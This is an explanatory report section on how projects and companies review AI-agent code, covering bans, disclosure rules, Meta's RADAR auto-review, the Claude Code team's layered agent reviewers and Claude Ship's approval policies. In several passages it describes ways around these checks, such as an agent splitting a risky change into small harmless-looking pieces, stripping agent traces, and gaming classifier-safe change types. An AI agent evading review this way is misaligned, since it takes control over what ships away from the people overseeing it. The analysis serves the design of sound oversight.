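It is hard to tell how common the problem was in 2025. In Raida's data, the typical repository received one or two agent pull requests in three months. Projects with at most five contributors averaged about 50, but a few very active projects accounted for most of those pull requests, and their agents probably belonged to the owners. Most of the research therefore describes developers who used agents on projects they already worked on, and the merge rates don't show how often strangers' agents succeed. The number of agent pull requests on GitHub has grown enormously since then.

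Open hostility was also rare in these data. Watanabe and colleagues found one pull request that someone had rejected because they did not trust Claude's code, and Nakashima and colleagues found one more among 545 rejections of agents' work. In the second case, the project's owner promised to "name and shame" such contributions and created a label for them, SLOP. Most of the rejections had no explanation, so distrust could have been more common than these two cases suggest.

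### Bans, disclosure rules and open acceptance

Few projects had a written policy when agents first arrived. Russo found a stated rule for agents in 7 of 316 repositories, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found guidance in 21, or 10.7% of its sample. Projects that have since adopted policies generally allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and a person accountable for the result, according to research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough*. The Linux kernel's labelling and sign-off rules are one example.

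The main argument for banning agent-written pull requests is that it saves maintainers time. A maintainer who can reject a pull request because an agent wrote it doesn't have to work out what is wrong with it, which may be the slowest part of the review. A ban also avoids uncertainty about who owns the code. Ehsani and colleagues found four rejections in which reviewers had raised licensing or ownership concerns. Volunteers also don't owe anybody a review, so a project whose members enjoy working with people can reasonably decline to supervise other people's software.

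But a ban is hard to enforce. AIDev can find agents' work only because of traces, such as a line in the commit message, that a contributor could remove in seconds. A ban would therefore mostly stop honest contributors, since careless ones would remove the traces. It would also turn away useful work, since merged agent changes appear to have been about as reliable as people's.

Better detection might help. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to recognise agents from how they write code and descriptions, after removing the marks they leave on purpose. But even an accurate detector would flag some human work. If agents wrote 20 of a project's 100 pull requests, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones would flag 18 agent pull requests and 4 human ones. Nearly one flag in five would be wrong, and a newcomer who is falsely accused may not come back.

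Disclosure rules let maintainers decide how closely to read a contribution. They also let a project that finds a fault in one agent's work search for that agent's other contributions. The research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* links such policies to more disclosure and longer review discussions. The policies may not have caused either, since projects that write them probably already care more about review.

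The eye-tracking experiment described earlier found that people spend longer on code with an AI label, so a contributor who follows a disclosure rule may wait longer than one who doesn't. Disclosure also doesn't shorten the queue. Requiring an accountable person does more, at least if maintainers enforce the requirement by asking questions, because someone who has to explain each change can't responsibly submit 164 of them in three days.

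Supporters of open acceptance would judge the code regardless of how it was written. Tests and scanners already apply equally to every contributor, and the studies of reverts and bugs give no clear reason to treat agents' merged code as worse. Maintainers also don't have to investigate contributors. Open acceptance suits a project that gets one or two agent pull requests every three months, because the maintainers can read them like any others. But it requires somebody to have time to judge the code, so it works worst in popular projects with few maintainers.

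A project can also limit pull requests without asking about tools, for example by allowing newcomers only one open pull request at a time until it has merged their first. This would restore some of the old filter, since a contributor who can open only one has a reason to check the code before submitting it. The hosting service can verify the facts this rule relies on, but people could evade it with extra accounts, and it would slow down a newcomer with ten good fixes. It would not have stopped the xz attacker, whose early patches were harmless.

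## Merging without human approval, by risk level

A volunteer project can limit how many changes strangers send it, but a company that pays for agents wants to merge their work. Several companies have therefore stopped asking a person to read every change. They sort changes into risk tiers by likely harm. People read the risky changes, automated checks handle the rest, and the company tries to make mistakes easy to undo. This gives reviewers more time for dangerous changes, but it works only if the company sorts changes correctly and can reverse the harm when a bad one gets through.

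### How Meta sorts its changes

The largest published example is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Over one year, significant lines per diff landed by people rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. Each developer therefore appears to have produced roughly three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs per developer to agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

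RADAR first classifies a diff by whether a person or a program wrote it, and then by which program. The source decides what the diff has to pass:

| Source | What Meta checks about the source | Risk threshold | AI review of each diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that makes a fixed edit | People approve the edit once | None | No |
| A program that uses AI to make edits | Its configuration | Set by each organisation | Yes |
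| A runbook for Meta's coding agent | Its record over 60 days | Safest 20%, or 50% if trusted | Yes |
| A person | Role, experience and on-call cover | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

RADAR checks each AI-written diff separately because a model may write something different each time. This isn't necessary for a program that renames a function in a thousand files, since it makes the same change in every file and people can review the program instead of its thousand diffs.

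A runbook is a prepared set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RACER, Meta's agent for carrying out runbooks, was landing about 3,000 diffs a week at the time of the study, 59% of them without human revisions. Before RADAR can land a runbook's diffs, the runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed diffs. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with "test" in their names, so that agents don't change the testing systems unsupervised.

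A short record without incidents is weak evidence that a runbook is safe. If a runbook has landed n diffs without an incident, a common statistical rule puts the highest plausible incident rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean diffs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 20 incidents a day if the runbook landed 2,000 diffs a day. After 30,000 clean diffs, the highest plausible rate falls to 0.01%, or one incident every five days at that volume. Meta therefore starts runbooks with low daily limits, and only those with an established record can reach 2,000. The record becomes less useful when Meta changes the model behind the agent, because a different model produced the earlier diffs.

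Next, RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that needs an additional review, whatever the diff's source. A machine learning model then gives each remaining diff a Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely it is to cause a production incident. A threshold of P20 lets through only the 20% of diffs with the lowest predicted risk, and P50 lets through half. Each organisation within Meta can set its own threshold, and one has relaxed it so far for diffs from programs that the score barely limits them.

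A language model then sorts every edit in the diff into a safe category, such as unused code, formatting, logging or new tests, or marks it as a risk. A possible bug, a security flaw or a major structural change disqualifies the diff. RADAR accepts the diff only if every edit falls into a safe category and the model reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated validation must also succeed. A diff written by a program then waits for a set period and lands unless a person rejects it.

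If a human-written diff passes the checks, its author may land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it doesn't need review at all. The default threshold is tighter for a person's diff than for one from a trusted runbook. This makes some sense because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while the same person might fix a spelling mistake and then rewrite the login page.

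### What the low incident rate shows

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720, handling as many as 25,000 in a day. Its diffs had one third the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. These figures show that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of changes this way without obvious disaster. They are much weaker evidence that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because it handles changes Meta already expects to be safe.

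Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs then cause only 40% of incidents, so their incident rate is

0.40 / 0.90 = 44% of the average.

The flagged diffs have six times the average rate and over 13 times the rate of the others. This gap comes entirely from sorting, so it would exist even if every diff got the same review.

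RADAR usually applies stricter thresholds than this, so sorting could create a larger gap. The exact size depends on how well the score separates diffs that are all fairly safe. If the scores of harmful and harmless diffs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the example above implies these results:

| Diffs that qualify | Share of all incidents they cause | Their incident rate compared with the rest |
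|---|---|---|
| Safest 50% | 6% | 1/15 |
| Safest 20% | 0.9% | 1/28 |
| Safest 5% | 0.07% | 1/71 |

Sorting alone could then produce a gap close to the one Meta reports. But this assumes bell curves. A less favourable curve through the same point gives a rate of about one fifth in all three rows, and the other exclusions and the AI review would then have to account for most of the gap.

The denominator also matters. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates out of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, although it landed only 62% of them. If all the reverts and incidents came from the diffs it landed, the revert rate for those was about 54% of the rate for other diffs, and the incident rate was about one thirty-first. These results are still good, but less impressive than the reported ones.

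Experts at Meta examined each incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant because it concerns what human review would have done with the same diffs. But people who already know how a fault caused an incident may find it hard to judge whether a reviewer would have noticed it.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the diffs were not assigned at random and that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident. A randomized experiment would give better evidence. Meta could send a random sample of the diffs that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers instead, then compare their incidents with those from the remaining qualifying diffs. Because incidents are so rare, the experiment would need a great many diffs, but Meta has up to 25,000 a day.

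Meta also relaxed the risk threshold during the rollout, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and its revert and incident rates still compared well with those of other diffs. The study doesn't give the earlier approval rate. It also doesn't report harm separately for the newly eligible diffs, so the overall average could hide a higher incident rate among them.

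Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a diff, which can't be literally true because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The reduction was about 77% if they mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, or about 70% if they mean 3.3 times as long. They also report a 35% reduction in the time diffs spent in review or waiting for it. RADAR gets easier diffs, which may explain part of both differences.

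These figures don't show whether total incidents at Meta rose or fell. If RADAR lets people spend more time on the risky diffs, the largest benefit would be fewer incidents among the diffs it doesn't handle. That would make RADAR's relative incident rate look worse, because the comparison group would have improved.

### The Claude Code team's layers

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses risk tiers for nearly all its work. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, which is in a separate repository from the company-wide one. Wang (2026) writes in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without more reverts or incidents. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the pull request waits for them.

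Before the author opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Once the pull request is open, CI runs on several platforms, and more agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the author sees only the bugs that pass the vote. A separate review looks for security flaws. A failed CI gate or an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

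A classifier then reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing code, CI files and the auto-updater among the protected areas, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Protecting the auto-updater is sensible because users receive fixes through it, so if a change breaks it, the team may be unable to deliver the repair.

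An approved change enters a merge queue. The team puts new features behind flags, which let it turn a feature off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get the change first, then users who want the latest version, and later those on the stable one. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and either fix the code, switch off the flag or revert the change.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Wang's figures are consistent with either a small rise or a fall in the total number of reverts. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 pull requests and reverted 50, then exactly doubling the merges and cutting the share by exactly 40% would give 2,000 merges and 60 reverts. The share would have to halve to keep the number of reverts at 50.

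That is much better than reverts doubling along with merges, but several other things may have contributed. Anthropic's models improved during those months, and the most recent changes had less time to go wrong. Teams can also use a flag to switch off a faulty feature instead of reverting it, so flags could lower the share of changes reverted without preventing any faults.

The process also had problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the AI reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change. This can be useful. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a case in which it found an old bug that kept wiping stored encryption keys. But an author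 who has to deal with old bugs before merging a small edit may wait a long time. InfoQ also reports that the team acknowledges its safeguards still lack one control.

Paddo's main objection is that all the voting reviewers are Claude, so they may share blind spots. Paddo's own process adds a model from another company after Claude's review. In 51 cases where both reviewed the same change, the second model found a serious bug 29 times. This is only a rough indication, since 12 of those 29 cases came from one large pull request and some of the bugs were introduced between the two reviews. Paddo also didn't compare these results with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs.

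The team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and drops any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions that doesn't improve the score. This should help prevent known failures from recurring, but a fault that nobody has noticed can't become a test case.

### Setting the tiers

Other companies can now buy a version of this process. The AI reviewer that Anthropic launched in March 2026 did not approve or block pull requests, so people still made the decision. On November 23, Anthropic launched Claude Ship. *Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (新智元, 2026) describes the launch as the first time Claude could sign off on a release. One agent reviews the code, another fixes failed tests and merge conflicts but may not approve anything, and a third can approve routine changes under rules the team wrote.

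The rules are kept in a policy file and can depend on which files a pull request changes, how many lines it has, who opened it, or a model's estimate of its risk. According to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a team might require two people to approve billing code but only one to approve test data that has passed AI review. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. Claude reads the policy from the main branch, so a pull request can't weaken the rules that apply to it. This avoids the weakness described earlier, where Copilot's reviewer reads its instructions from the branch under review.

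A small mistake in the policy can still remove human review. If the policy requires one person, the author of the change may count as that person, so nobody else has to look. If it requires nobody, a bot's pull request can merge without any person seeing it. Claude may also approve a change that no AI has reviewed, because a rule that lets Claude approve doesn't start a review. And if GitHub's branch rule requires one approval, Claude's can satisfy it. The Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, but its customers have to set up that restriction themselves.

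Teams can first run the policy in an observation mode, which shows what it would decide without enforcing it. They could do this for a few months while people still approve every change, then count the harmful changes the policy would have let through unread. That would be a better test than a low revert rate after the policy takes effect, because people would have reviewed the changes it rated low-risk too.

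Choosing what to measure is harder. A score like Meta's predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident, but the expected loss also depends on how bad the incident would be:

expected loss = chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a change to the colour of the login page has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 loss, so the expected loss is 50 cents. Another change, to the page where support staff unlock accounts, has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing customer data, but that would cost $5 million, so the expected loss is $500. The second change would rank as safer by probability alone, even though its expected loss is a thousand times as large. Rules for particular files can correct this if someone remembers to list the support page.

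Authors can also get around the tiers. A developer in a hurry, or an agent trying to finish a task, could split one risky change into five small ones that each look harmless. An attacker could choose a type of change that the classifier treats as safe. Meta's AI reviewer treats new tests and updates to static files as signs of safety, but the attacker in the xz case hid malicious code in binary test files. RADAR has other checks that might catch such a file, and attackers don't normally have accounts at Meta. Even so, a few changes from the lowest tier should probably go to a person at random, so that authors can't predict which changes will be reviewed by a person.

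### Banning human review or requiring it

Some companies go further than tiers. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a security software company whose instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They also mention OpenAI among the companies that have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and Debian, a Linux distribution, require human review of every pull request for security and so that a person is responsible.

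There is a case for banning human review, even though it sounds reckless. If people approve changes they have barely read, the team may be relying on a safeguard that does very little. Without that approval, the team has to build tests and monitoring that work on their own, and people can spend their time specifying what the software should do and trying out the result. A team that automates only part of the process may never have to do this work.

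A ban works best when people can specify correct behaviour, and when failures are visible and easy to reverse. An image converter could meet these conditions, since the team can compare millions of outputs with the originals. The unlock page doesn't meet them unless somebody has already specified who may use it.

Requiring a person to review every change keeps someone responsible for each one, but the earlier evidence on overloaded reviewers suggests that many reviews would be shallow unless the team merged fewer changes or hired more reviewers. Debian and OWASP can reasonably choose slower development, because a fault in widely used software may harm people who had no say in the decision. The owners of an internal tool might reasonably decide against slowing down.

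Most developers seem to be moving towards a middle position, in which they still review code but look at different things. Of 322 developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% said their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. This division of labour resembles risk tiers, but it divides the questions within each change rather than the changes themselves. It also protects against some mistakes in sorting changes by risk, since a person still sees every change. But a person who checks only the design of the unlock page could still overlook its missing permission check.

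### What rollback cannot undo

Cheap reversal is what makes it reasonable to let some faults through. The loss from a fault can be written as

L = d × t + K,

where d is the damage per hour while the fault is active, t is the number of hours until someone undoes the change, and K is the damage that remains afterwards. If a broken lockout blocks 120 customers an hour, a team that takes five hours to restore the old version affects 600 of them. A team that does it in ten minutes affects 20. A gradual release also lowers d, because the fault reaches only 1% of customers at first. Neither measure reduces K.

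Rollback also requires someone to notice the fault. Customers who can't log in complain within minutes, but those whose data is visible to a stranger usually don't know. A gradual release can therefore expand from 1% of users to everyone without anyone noticing a serious fault like this. Frequent merging also makes rollback harder. If a team merges 200 changes a day and discovers a fault after three days, there are 600 newer changes. Some may depend on the faulty code, so undoing it could break them.

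Four kinds of harm mostly fall under K:

| Harm | What reverting the code leaves behind | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Copies in other people's hands | Limited access to the data, and review before release |
| Deleted or altered records | Missing or wrong data | Separate backups and a delay before final deletion |
| A hidden backdoor | Stolen keys and other ways in | Independent review, and new keys after discovery |
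| Lost understanding | A team that can't explain its own code | People who regularly read and change the code |

Leaked data is the clearest case of harm that a later fix can't undo. According to paddo, one of the bugs that Claude passed and another model caught let one user read another user's files. The team could fix it with one line, but if it had reached users first, someone might already have read those files. Any change that affects who can read private data therefore belongs in a high tier, even if it is short and the classifier is confident.

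Restoring the old code does not bring back deleted records, though a backup sometimes can. Altered records can be worse than missing ones. If a faulty merge pays some refunds twice for three days, restoring a backup from before the merge would erase three days of correct orders along with the wrong refunds, so people would have to sort out the refunds individually. Some customers will also have spent the money. The team could lower the risk by running the new code alongside the old and comparing the results before letting it change any records.

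A hidden backdoor may cause no visible damage until someone uses it, so a smooth gradual release and a low incident rate are both weak evidence that there isn't one. By the time the team removes it, an attacker may have copied passwords or created other ways in. The team then also has to replace every exposed credential, as in the Cline case. Rollback may not be possible for customers who run the software on their own machines and rarely update it.

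A team loses its understanding of the code over thousands of changes, so reverting any one of them won't restore it. A member of the Claude Code team told Willison that "no one knows every branching part of the codebase". They argued that this need not be a serious problem, because the code serves as a specification and an agent can rewrite it if there are good tests. Few people fully understood large programs before agents either. But code doesn't always show whether anyone intended what it does. An agent that rewrites the login page might preserve a lockout that strangers can trigger, because the lockout is in the old code and consistent with all the tests.

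Review used to spread some of this knowledge. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of respondents said code review had become less useful for learning new approaches to coding, and 28% disagreed. Adams and colleagues argue that the loss at Meta is acceptable so far, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but warn that this may change as RADAR takes on more. A colleague learns more from reading a change to how accounts lock than from reading one that removes unused code, and will then find it easier to decide during an outage which change to undo and what else depends on it.
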